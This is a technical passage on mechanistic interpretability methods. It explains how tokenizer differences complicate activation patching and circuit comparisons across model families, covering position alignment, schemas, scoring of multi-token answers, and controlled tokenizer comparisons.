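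Llama's lead could come from its three-digit tokens or from its size, which is four times that of Gemma 2 2B and 16 times that of Qwen2.5 0.5B. It is unclear which, because the table has no large model with one-digit tokens, and its only small model with multi-digit tokens is GPT-2 small, which scores far below the others but is also the smallest and oldest of the four. The models also differ in training data. Gemma and Qwen have the same digit rule, yet their addition scores differ by 0.44, so other factors can matter a great deal.

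Limited lookahead can explain only a small part of Gemma's errors. The tens digits add up to 9 in about a tenth of the addition problems, so guessing the carry in those cases would lower accuracy by about 5 points, and Gemma loses 26. Larger models with one-digit tokens also do much better on similar tasks. In tests by Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B got 98.5% of three-digit additions right, against 100% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison isn't conclusive, because those problems came with a worked example and had no carries, which are the main difficulty with one-digit tokens. Running Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on *MIB*'s own problems would be a better test, because both are close to Llama in size.

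The benchmark's circuit results don't help with this question, because Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuit search on the grounds that these models give each digit its own token. GPT-2 small can't provide a baseline either. It gets almost no answers right, so addition, unlike the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, has no GPT-2 small circuit to replicate.

Mueller and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma in a separate search for a representation of the carry. For example, they ran the model on 17 + 25 and replaced the part of the vector thought to hold the carry with the same part from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If that part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With the best layer and method, Llama's answers matched the prediction 66% of the time and Gemma's 46%. They call the first result a faint sign of success and the second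 no better than chance, and they think the tokenizers probably explain the difference.

That is plausible, but the models' sizes also differ. Mueller and colleagues replaced activations only within the prompt, which may also have put Gemma at a disadvantage. In 17 + 25, the carry affects Gemma's first digit, which the model predicts at the end of the prompt. In 47 + 85, the carry affects only the second digit, and Gemma may not compute it until it has written the first digit. Analysing sums below and above 100 separately would show whether this matters.

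## Aligning positions and scoring answers of unequal length

When a tokenizer splits a name, year or multi-digit sum into several tokens, a researcher who patches activations has to decide which positions in one prompt correspond to which in another, and how to turn an answer of several tokens into a single score.

Patching requires positions to correspond within each pair of prompts. Positions also have to correspond across pairs, because researchers average the results over hundreds of sentences. Filtering and padding help align positions within a pair. A schema, which is a list of labelled spans, lets researchers average over pairs of different lengths.

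### Making the two prompts in a pair match

The usual solution is to discard pairs whose token counts differ. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted input, does this. It also limits patching to replaced words and spelling errors, because removing or inserting words would change the length. A spelling error often splits a word into more tokens, so the spelling errors that remain may be unrepresentative.

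Prompts of equal length can still have the same role at different positions. Suppose two prompts begin "When Monk and Mary" and "When Mary and Monk", and the tokenizer splits "Monk" into two tokens. If the rest of the sentence is the same, both prompts have the same number of tokens, but "and" is at position 4 in the first and position 3 in the second. Comparing the start and end of every span catches this error.

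Padding adds filler tokens to the shorter prompt. Google DeepMind used it in a study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Replying to a reader's question, one of the researchers guessed that some of the athletes' names had two tokens and others three or more. The team therefore padded the prompts on the left and masked the padding so the model couldn't attend to it. The researcher added that they could have used only the two-token names instead.

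Padding is harmless only if it is masked correctly. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) reports that even small amounts of unmasked padding changed the internal representations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Pythia carries an extra risk because it uses the same token for padding and BOS. A script that masks every token with that ID also masks a real BOS token, which several heads in the DeepMind study attend to when they don't attend to the athlete's name.

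Left padding also moves the sentence to later positions. This makes no difference to a model with rotary encoding, such as Llama, but GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, so the software has to start numbering at the first real token. Without this correction, padding would change GPT-2's input but not Llama's. A simple test is to run a few prompts with and without padding and check that the logits agree apart from rounding.

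Padding the start of a prompt aligns only the tokens after the last difference in length. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of distilled DeepSeek R1 models, instead pads each segment of the prompt separately. It warns that this padding can change the model's answer, and discards samples whose absolute logit difference exceeds 5 after alignment. This limit removes only extreme cases, since a much smaller change could still reverse a close decision.

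Another option is to leave the lengths unequal and map positions by interpolation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for prompts about rewards at different times, in which amounts and dates vary in length. It uses fixed markers in the template as anchors and spaces the positions between them evenly:

new position = a′ + (b′ − a′) × (p − a) / (b − a)

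Here p is a position between anchors a and b in one prompt, and a′ and b′ are the same anchors in the other. This mapping is reasonable for long passages but unreliable for single words. If the anchors are "The" and "lasted", the word "war" in "The war lasted" maps to position 2.5 in "The Black Plague lasted", halfway between "Black" and "Plague". Which word receives the patch then depends on the rounding rule.

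### Patching the last token or the whole span

Patching only the last token of a name avoids the problem of unequal lengths, because every name has exactly one last token. This works if the model has already moved the information it needs about the name to that position, which happens in the early layers.

In the DeepMind study, a probe at the last token of an athlete's name identified the athlete's sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. Replacing attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages lowered accuracy only slightly, so the model had mostly combined the name's tokens before layer 2. The heads that produced the answer also attended mainly to the name's last token. Patching that token in the middle layers should therefore transfer the sport, but patching it in layer 0 would replace little more than the final piece of the surname.

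Unlike sport recall, the indirect-object task requires the model to write the name, and some heads may read the name's first token instead of its last. If the clean name is Emiko (Emi, ko) and the corrupted one is Monk (Mon, k), patching only the last token leaves Mon at the first position and puts a representation of Emiko at the second. A weak result could then mean that the last token is unimportant, or that other heads are still reading Mon.

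Patching the whole span removes the hybrid, but it requires names of equal length and doesn't show which token matters. The result is a useful upper reference for the single-token patches. If patching the whole span restores 90% of the clean behaviour and patching the last token restores only 50%, the 40-point difference depends on the earlier tokens, alone or in combination with the last one.

### Scoring connections at each position

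Patching every component at every position takes many runs, so researchers often use an approximation. Haklay and colleagues start from edge attribution patching, which scores edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another's input. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) ≈ (z\*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

- zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, and z\*ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual prompt.
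- M is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference.
- ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v, which gives the change in M for a small change in that input.

The formula applies to components at the same position. To add connections between positions, Haklay and colleagues link each head at position t to every position up to t with three edges, for the query, key and value. They replace one of these vectors with its counterfactual version, recompute the head's output at t, and multiply the change in output by the gradient of M at that output. For a query edge, they change only the attention score between the two positions.

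They then build the circuit backwards from the logits at the last position. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the existing circuit. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, they remove any component with no path from the input embeddings.

The scores are only estimates, because the gradient calculation treats effects as proportional to the change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ordinary approximation underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4. The head ranks 7th by direct patching and 27th by the approximation. The study scored whole heads instead of edges, but its result is a good reason to check the most important edges by patching them directly.

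### How ignoring position distorts the ranking

Many automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues illustrate two resulting errors with small numbers:

| Example | Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
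| | F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects, but they cancel out, so it ranks last. Edge D has the largest single-position effect in its group, but it ranks below edges with moderate effects at both positions.

To find out how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in several ways. To test for cancellation, they compared a ranking that adds signed scores over positions with one that adds absolute scores. To test for overestimation, they compared a ranking by the sum of absolute scores with one by the largest absolute score at any position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data.

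| Edges compared | Differ through cancellation | Control | Differ through overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The differences are much larger than the choice of sentences would produce. But neither ranking in each comparison is known to be correct, so the differences don't show that 17% of the edges in an ordinary circuit are wrong. Testing the finished circuits is more informative.

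Haklay and colleagues tested each circuit by disabling every edge outside it and comparing the result with the full model. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on M divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find the circuit and another 500 to test it.

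On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, circuits with positions were about as faithful as circuits without them, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction follows from the definition, since a circuit without positions must include each chosen edge at every position. On the indirect-object task, circuits with positions also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. The full graphs for this task average about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, so a fixed number of edges is a far smaller share of the Llama graph.

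They also tested Llama-3-8B on sentences in which it resolves a pronoun according to a gender stereotype. Circuits with positions again needed fewer edges to reach high hard faithfulness. But soft faithfulness fell sharply for small circuits, apparently because these circuits favoured the correct answer while the full model favoured the stereotyped one. A circuit can therefore contain important components and still misrepresent the model's behaviour, so both measures are worth reporting.

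*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without aligning positions, using gradients with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt. The ten highest-ranked heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small all belong to the published circuit. But because the same weights operate at every position, the method doesn't show where in the sentence a component matters, and opposite effects at different positions can still cancel.

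### A schema for "war" and "Black Plague"

Position-specific scores are easy to average when every prompt has the same layout. When layouts differ, Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides every prompt into the same spans in the same order and assigns each token to exactly one span. In their example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both be the event in a greater-than prompt.

With GPT-2's tokens for the year, and assuming one token for each word in "Black Plague", part of the schema looks like this:

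| Span | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | "The Black Plague lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2 | 2–3 |
| "lasted" | 3 | 4 |
| Start century | 7 | 8 |
| Last two digits of start year | 8 | 9 |
| End century | 12 | 13 |

The schema defines an abstract graph in which each span counts as one position. An abstract edge e from span A to span B stands for a set of real edges in each prompt x:

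f(e, x) = all edges of the same type in x from a token in A to a token in B

Its score is the sum over those edges, averaged over the N prompts in the dataset:

score(e) = (1 / N) × Σₓ Σ score(e′), where the inner sum covers every e′ in f(e, x)

This example uses invented scores for one head's value edge from the event to "lasted". The "war" prompt has one such edge, which scores 0.30. In the other prompt, the edge from "Black" scores −0.10 and the edge from "Plague" scores 0.60, for a total of 0.50. The abstract edge's score is the mean across the two prompts, (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40.

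Haklay and colleagues build the circuit from the abstract edges, then test it by projecting it back onto each prompt. If this abstract edge is in the circuit, it maps to one real edge in the "war" prompt and two in the "Black Plague" prompt, including the negatively scored edge from "Black". The circuit's real size therefore varies across prompts, and they report the average size.

The counterfactual for each prompt still has to match it position by position, because the scoring formula subtracts one activation from another. "The Black Plague" needs a counterfactual whose event is also two tokens long. A schema lets researchers average that pair with the "war" pair, but not patch one into the other.

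The spans also have to appear in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues analysed the two name orders of the indirect-object task separately. Putting both names in one span would have let them combine the orders, but it would also have mixed the signals from the right and wrong names.

Some schemas were written by hand, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others from 15 sample prompts. The better automatic version also gave Claude information about which tokens strongly influenced the model's output. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas appeared slightly better in the main results, but the difference didn't look significant across repeated trials.

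Applying a schema automatically was less reliable. Claude's labels matched a human's for 81.5% to 100% of spans, depending on the task, and in one run it produced valid divisions for only 48.1% of prompts. Researchers who generate their own prompts from templates can skip this step by recording where each slot begins and ends.

These experiments provide little evidence about words that a tokenizer splits. The greater-than nouns and years had uniform token counts, and the professions in the pronoun task were all single tokens. The spans that varied in length were mainly phrases such as "to the store,". Testing schemas on split names would require a new dataset.

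### What a span's total can hide

Adding scores within a span can bring back the cancellation that position-specific scoring was meant to prevent. If the edge from "Black" scored −0.50 and the edge from "Plague" scored 0.50, the total for that prompt would be zero. The head would appear irrelevant to the event, although it responds strongly to both words.

A total can also hide how a model combines the tokens in a span. When a head at "Plague" attends to "Black", the schema records an edge from the event span to itself. It records the same abstract edge when a head at "war" attends to its own position. A researcher comparing models at this level could conclude that two models have the same circuit even though one is combining tokens and the other has only a single token in the span.

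Longer spans also contain more edges. A head has one value edge between two one-token spans, but six between a two-token span and a later three-token span. The summed effect of these edges can be large even if each effect is small, which is another form of overestimation. In a comparison of model families, names would tend to score higher under the tokenizer that splits more words.

Dividing a name into "earlier tokens" and "last token" keeps the two roles separate. For a one-token name, the "earlier tokens" span is empty, which the method of Haklay and colleagues allows. But the average is still taken over all N prompts. If an edge from the earlier tokens scores 0.50 in the 20% of prompts with split names, its overall score is 0.10, and it may drop out of the circuit. Averaging separately over prompts with whole names and prompts with split names avoids this.

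### Scoring an answer of several tokens

Almost all circuit studies use one-token answers, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). When the answers are longer, there are four common ways to calculate a score:

- The first-token score compares the first tokens of the right and wrong answers.
- The first-difference score adds any shared tokens to the prompt, then compares the next ones.
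- The whole-answer score compares the total log-probabilities of the two answers.
- The length-normalized score divides each total by the number of tokens in that answer.

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones already in place:

log P(Emiko) = log P(Emi) + log P(ko | Emi)

Suppose the right answer is Emiko, split into Emi and ko, and the wrong one is Emilee, split into Emi and lee. After "gave a drink to", the model gives Emi a probability of 0.60. After Emi, it gives ko 0.80 and lee 0.15. The first-token score compares Emi with itself, so it is log(0.60 / 0.60) = 0, even though the model gives the right name a much higher probability.

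In a second example, the right answer is Mary, with a probability of 0.20, and the wrong one is Monk. The model gives Mon a probability of 0.30 and then k a probability of 0.50, because Mon could also begin other words, such as Monica. The probability of Monk is therefore 0.15. The four scores, in natural logarithms, are:

| Score | Emiko against Emilee | Mary against Monk |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.00 | −0.41 |
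| First difference | 1.67 | −0.41 |
| Whole answer | 1.67 | 0.29 |
| Length-normalized | 0.84 | −0.66 |

Only the whole-answer score gives the right sign and size in both cases. The first-difference score is enough for Emiko and Emilee because neither name has any tokens after the first one that differs. For Mary and Monk, it counts everything that begins with Mon as Monk.

The first-difference score is also calculated as if the model had already produced the shared tokens. If Emi had a probability of only 0.01, the score would still be 1.67, although the model would rarely reach the choice between ko and lee. Reporting the probability of the shared tokens shows how often it would.

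Length normalization is common in multiple-choice tests, where longer answers would otherwise tend to score lower. It is a poor choice for names, because the last pieces of a name are often easy to predict and raise the per-token average. In the example, it makes Monk look more likely than Mary, even though the model would write Mary more often. It also makes the score depend on the tokenizer, since a name with the same total probability gets a different average when it is split into two tokens than into three. Dividing by the number of characters would at least use the same divisor in every model.

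If both answers have the same number of tokens throughout the dataset, length normalization does not change the usual patching score, because the score is a ratio and the divisor cancels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, calculates this ratio for each pair and averages it over templates and token lengths. The ratio becomes unstable when a pair's clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, so a few such pairs can dominate an average.

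Whole-answer scores are not comparable when one answer is the beginning of the other. If the wrong name were just Emi, its probability would include every case in which the model goes on to write Emiko or Emilee. Ending both answers with the same token, such as a full stop, fixes this.

When a tokenizer splits Emiko into Emi and ko, the model predicts Emi at the end of the prompt and ko at the position of Emi. A head may act at either position, so a researcher who patches heads only at the end of the prompt can miss those that help predict ko.

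Some tasks have no single wrong answer to compare with. For these, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* proposes two measures based on KL divergence, which measures how much the patched model's probabilities differ from the original's. Next-token patching supplies the correct earlier tokens and adds up the divergence at each step. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of complete answers, so each possible first token counts in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. Joint-token patching better reflects what the model would write, but it usually requires approximation because the number of possible answers grows quickly with answer length.

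KL divergence doesn't distinguish between a patch that favours the wrong name and one that favours a word such as "the". The whole-answer score is therefore easier to interpret for tasks with a right and a wrong answer, and the only extra computation it requires is a separate run for each answer.

### A checklist for clean and corrupted prompts

1. Tokenize the complete prompts with the same BOS setting as in the experiment, and record where each span starts and ends.
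2. Within each pair, give every span the same number of tokens in both prompts. Equal total length is not enough.
3. Change only the span under study, and check whether the right and wrong answers share their first token.
4. If the prompts contain padding, confirm that removing it leaves the logits unchanged.
5. Confirm that the model prefers the right answer on the clean prompt, and that the clean and corrupted scores differ enough to divide by the gap.
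6. Repeat the main result with a second kind of corruption. Zhang and colleagues note that the choice of corruption can change which components a search finds.
7. Analyse different name orders and token counts separately before averaging over them.
8. Choose the scoring rule before looking at the circuits, and use the same one for every model.
9. Report how many pairs each filter removed for each model, since the remaining sentences may differ between families.

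## Separating the tokenizer's effect from other differences between models

Two model families may still seem to use different circuits after a researcher has aligned the prompts and scored the whole answers. The tokenizer could contribute to this difference through how the prompt is divided into tokens and through which tokens the model learned to read and predict during training. Researchers can study the first effect by changing the prompt, but the second is built into the weights, so studying it requires models trained with different tokenizers.

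Each of the following designs rules out some of the other explanations.

| Design | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained alike except for the tokenizer | Architecture, source of training text, starting weights | Tokenizers differ in several properties at once |
| Different splits of one word in one model | Weights and word | The model rarely saw the forced splits in training |
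| Prompts that every model tokenizes alike | Tokens and positions in the prompt | Mostly common words, and the effect on training remains |
| Families with the same digit rule | How numbers are split | Few families, with many other differences |
| The redesigned template run on GPT-2 as well | Model and tokenizer | GPT-2 may fail the new task |

### Models trained alike except for the tokenizer

TokSuite, a collection of 14 models by Altıntaş and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled experiment. The models have the same architecture (based on Llama-3.2-1B), training data and starting weights, but each has a different tokenizer. The tokenizers include those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

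To give the models matching starting weights, the researchers merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and assigned each entry a starting vector. A token such as "John" with its leading space therefore began with the same vector in every model whose vocabulary included it.

Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so the amount of text differed by tokenizer. It was roughly 100 GB with the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer and 471 GB with Gemma 2's. Using equal amounts of text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which Altıntaş and colleagues considered a worse problem. They also trained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the amount affects accuracy on ordinary questions but doesn't explain differences in robustness.

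The measure of robustness was the relative loss of accuracy when a question contains, for example, typing errors or unusual formatting. The average loss ranged from 17% with TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with 32,000 tokens, to 27% with Mistral AI's Tekken. It was 25% with GPT-2's tokenizer and 26% with those of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. These four tokenizers, which matter most for circuit replications, therefore hardly differ on this measure, but models with similar behaviour can still have different circuits.

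No published study seems to have compared circuits in the TokSuite models. These models have probably trained long enough to learn the indirect object identification (IOI) task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that name-mover heads emerged in Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, and each TokSuite model saw about 40 billion tokens of English alone.

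The suite could also help explain why Busigin and Pinter found that GPT-2 models assemble words in later layers than Llama does. All 14 models use rotary position encoding, so if the one with GPT-2's tokenizer also assembled words late, the tokenizer would be a likely cause.

A comparison of two TokSuite models can use names that only one of the tokenizers splits. Let A₁ and B₁ be the two models' scores on names that are whole in A and split in B, and let A₂ and B₂ be their scores on names that are split in A and whole in B. The average cost of splitting a name is then:

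splitting cost = ½ × [(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)]

In an invented example, if the repetition effects are 3.0 (A₁) and 2.2 (B₁) for the first set of names, and 2.4 (A₂) and 2.8 (B₂) for the second, then splitting a name into several tokens reduces the effect by ½ × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6. A general advantage of one model cancels, and so does a difference in difficulty between the two sets. The same formula works for GPT-2 and Llama, but less reliably, because a name that is a single token in only one of these families may also be more common in that family's training text, and this advantage would not cancel.

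TokSuite has one model per tokenizer, so it doesn't show how much two training runs with the same tokenizer would differ. Its 14 tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, digit rules and learning algorithm, so comparing the models doesn't show which property of a tokenizer matters.

*Tokenizer ablations*, a collection of 220 models on Hugging Face, is better suited to studying individual tokenizer properties. It covers 94 tokenizers, and models with the same training setup saw the same documents in the same order. Two of the tokenizers have the same algorithm, training data and vocabulary size but different pre-tokenization patterns. Judging by their names, one tokenizer in this pair groups digits from the right, so comparing the two could isolate the effect of digit alignment.

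These models are less suitable for the IOI task. They have a component that mixes information from the previous token into each position, which could replace part of what previous-token heads do. They were also trained on only 3.5 to 20 billion tokens, so name-mover heads may barely have formed in some of them.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) adds two sets of smaller models that differ in their tokenizers. The models in one set have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 entries per vector, like GPT-2 small, but use Llama 1's architecture. They would allow a comparison at the original circuit's scale.

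### Changing the split inside one model

Researchers can also split the same word in different ways and give each version to the same model, as Busigin and Pinter did. The weights and the word stay the same, so any change in the circuit must come from the split. Busigin and Pinter's results depended strongly on where they cut the word, so a single forced split is not enough to estimate the general effect of splitting.

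Researchers can use the same method to imitate another family's tokenizer. Llama 3 has tokens for single digits, so a researcher can bypass its tokenizer and enter 1732 as 1, 7, 3 and 2, the way Gemma 2 receives it. If Llama 3 still compares years accurately and its circuit resembles Gemma's, the way the number is split explains much of the original difference. If accuracy falls sharply, the test is inconclusive, because numbers rarely took this form in Llama 3's training data.

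The test can't be run in reverse, because Gemma 2 has no token for 173. The test also changes only Llama 3's input, so the model would still tend to write its answers in groups of up to three digits.

### Comparing existing families

If every model tokenizes the prompts the same way, split words in those prompts can't explain a difference between the models' circuits. But the tokenizer also affects training. A model whose tokenizer splits many names has had more training in combining the pieces, and its circuit may reflect that even when each name in the test prompts is a single token.

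Comparing model families that share a rule for tokenizing digits provides another check. If the rule causes some feature of a circuit, that feature should be similar in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 but different in Llama 3. In the yes-or-no comparisons by Bhardia and colleagues, Gemma 2 instead resembled Llama 3.

With only three families, even a result that fitted the rule would be weak evidence. If each family had an even chance of having the feature, the pattern would fit the rule one time in four. Adding Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 to the comparison would lower that chance to one in sixteen.

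Comparing model families that share a tokenizer, such as GPT-2 and OPT, gives a rough idea of how much architecture and training data matter on their own.

Running a redesigned template on GPT-2 separates the effect of the new wording from that of the new model. This check only works for tasks that GPT-2 can still do, which rules out most arithmetic for GPT-2 small.

### What published replications can show

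Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout 300 billion tokens of training. On the IOI task, they found much the same algorithm in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head acted as a name mover only from about 4 billion to 30 billion tokens, but the algorithm stayed the same. The circuits also differed slightly between model sizes. For example, the circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads.

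All Pythia models share a tokenizer, so this consistency doesn't show what happens when the tokenizer changes. Tigges and colleagues warn that their results may be specific to Pythia. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites their study, along with others, to support the claim that similar circuits recur across models and scales. Their study supports the claim about scale, but only within the Pythia family.

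Tigges and colleagues found one difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared, suppress the right name in GPT-2 small but the wrong one in Pythia. The tokenizer is only one possible cause, since the two families also differ in architecture and training text.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) provides a more direct test across families by comparing Pythia 1B with two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Every word in the IOI prompts is a single token in all three models. The tokenizers also seem closely related, since the first OLMo models used a modified version of the GPT-NeoX tokenizer.

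Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads removed | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads removed | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads removed | +7 | −17 | −18 |
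| S-inhibition heads removed | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The heads whose removal lowers accuracy the most differ between models: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by more than removing the name movers lowered it. Xu concludes that researchers should search for the circuit from scratch in every model. Split words can't explain these differences. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain Pythia's 82-point drop either, because removing its previous-token heads had no effect on its greater-than accuracy.

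The circuits are more similar than a ranking by largest loss suggests. Removing the S-inhibition heads reduced accuracy by almost the same amount in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE, removing them left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore seem to help separate the two names in all three models.

Xu tested only one training run of each model, although an earlier experiment with a much smaller model had found different induction heads in different runs. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in the original study and 99% in *MIB*. The most likely explanation is an error in Xu's GPT-2 test, so the other results need independent confirmation.

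Few comparable studies cover Gemma, Llama and Qwen. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two that include Gemma models. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that different IOI templates produce different circuits within GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found consistent circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish, but only in Gemma 2B. Neither description mentions how the researchers handled split words.

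The following table compares the IOI studies.

| Study | Models | Token filter | Could split names explain a difference between families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | Names chosen for GPT-2 | Not applicable: one family |
| Xu | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE 1B-7B | Every word single in all three | No |
| Mueller and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Names single in all four | No, but other words may be split |
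| Haklay and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B | Names chosen for GPT-2 | Yes |
| Franco and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | Unclear | Unclear |

### How much circuits vary without a new tokenizer

Even with one model and one tokenizer, repeated searches can find different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this variation in five Pythia models, using a task in which the model must continue a repeated sequence of unrelated single-token words. They sorted the words into four bands by frequency in the training text. For each band, and for a mixed control set, they ran the search three times with newly sampled words.

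The table shows the average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either.

| Model | Same frequency band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% |

If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 38.5% means each contains about 56% of the other's edges. So in Pythia-1.4B, nearly half of a circuit's edges can change when the researcher draws a new sample of similar words.

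Most of these changes had little effect on what the circuits could do. In the four larger models, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges the search selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structural differences alone aren't enough to show that two circuits use different mechanisms.

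They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. This makes it unlikely that the method simply misses real differences in mechanism. But the analysis gives each edge one score for all token positions, so it could miss differences in where a circuit operates, which matter particularly when one tokenizer splits a name and another doesn't.

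Word frequency could also confound a comparison of split and whole names unless the researcher matches the names for frequency. In the four larger models, rare words produced somewhat larger circuits than common ones. In Pythia-410M, for example, the circuits contained 4.9% of all edges for rare words and 4.1% for common ones. The pattern did not hold on a subject–verb agreement task.

Researchers can't calculate edge overlap between families, because a head in GPT-2 has no fixed counterpart in Llama. They can instead compare how much each type of head contributes, and subtract the variation between repeated searches:

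excess difference = D(A, B) − ½ × [D(A, A′) + D(B, B′)]

Suppose that S-inhibition heads contribute 40% of the effect in one model and 25% in the other, a difference of 15 percentage points. If repeating the search with new prompts changes the result by 10 points in one model and 12 in the other, the average variation within a model is 11 points, and the difference between the models exceeds it by only 4. Averaging this excess over several repeats is more reliable, because one pair of searches gives a poor estimate of the variation.

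Repeating the circuit search on new prompts shows how much the search results vary, but not how much circuits vary between training runs. Measuring variation between runs requires several models trained the same way from different random starting weights, which developers rarely release for large models.

Within one model, a transfer test is more informative than comparing which edges two circuits share. The researcher finds one circuit using names that are single tokens and another using names split into several tokens, then tests each circuit on the other kind of name. If both circuits work on both kinds, the differences between their edges are not good evidence that the mechanisms differ.

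### Artefact or part of the mechanism

Whether researchers should remove the tokenizer's effect depends on what they want to explain. To find out whether Llama and GPT-2 choose between two names in the same way, it makes sense to use names that are a single token in both models. But ordinary text also contains names that Llama's tokenizer splits into several tokens, so a full account of how Llama processes names has to include how it combines those tokens.

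The case for treating the tokenizer as part of the mechanism is stronger for arithmetic. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue, as *Modular Arithmetic* does, that models with different answer tokens learn different tasks, and they test this directly. They trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokens for the operands and the answer separately. They wrote the numbers in reverse, starting with the units, so the model never had to look ahead for a carry.

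The table shows the accuracy of the best training runs and which of the answer's digits linear probes could decode just before the model began to write it.

| Operands | Answer | Accuracy | Readable digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Separate digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Separate digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three |

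The readable digits depend only on how the model writes its answer. Baeumel and colleagues report that learning speed and accuracy also depend on the answer's format, but the accuracies in the table don't fit that claim well. Among the models that write whole numbers, those that read separate digits were 13.6 points more accurate, so the format of the operands can affect accuracy too.

These models have only four layers and write numbers backwards, so the results may not apply fully to Llama or Gemma. If the results do apply, giving both models the same input tokens won't make their tasks the same. Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning. About 10% reported how the models split numbers, while 69% compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

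*Tokenizer ablations* takes a similar position, calling the changed token sequence "the effect under study, not a confound to remove". That is reasonable for a collection built to study tokenizers, but in a comparison of model families it would be a mistake to attribute the same effect to the architecture or the training data.

On either view, researchers still have to correct misaligned patches and incomplete scores. Reporting results separately for single-token names and names split into several tokens lets them distinguish how a model chooses between names from how it assembles a name from its tokens.

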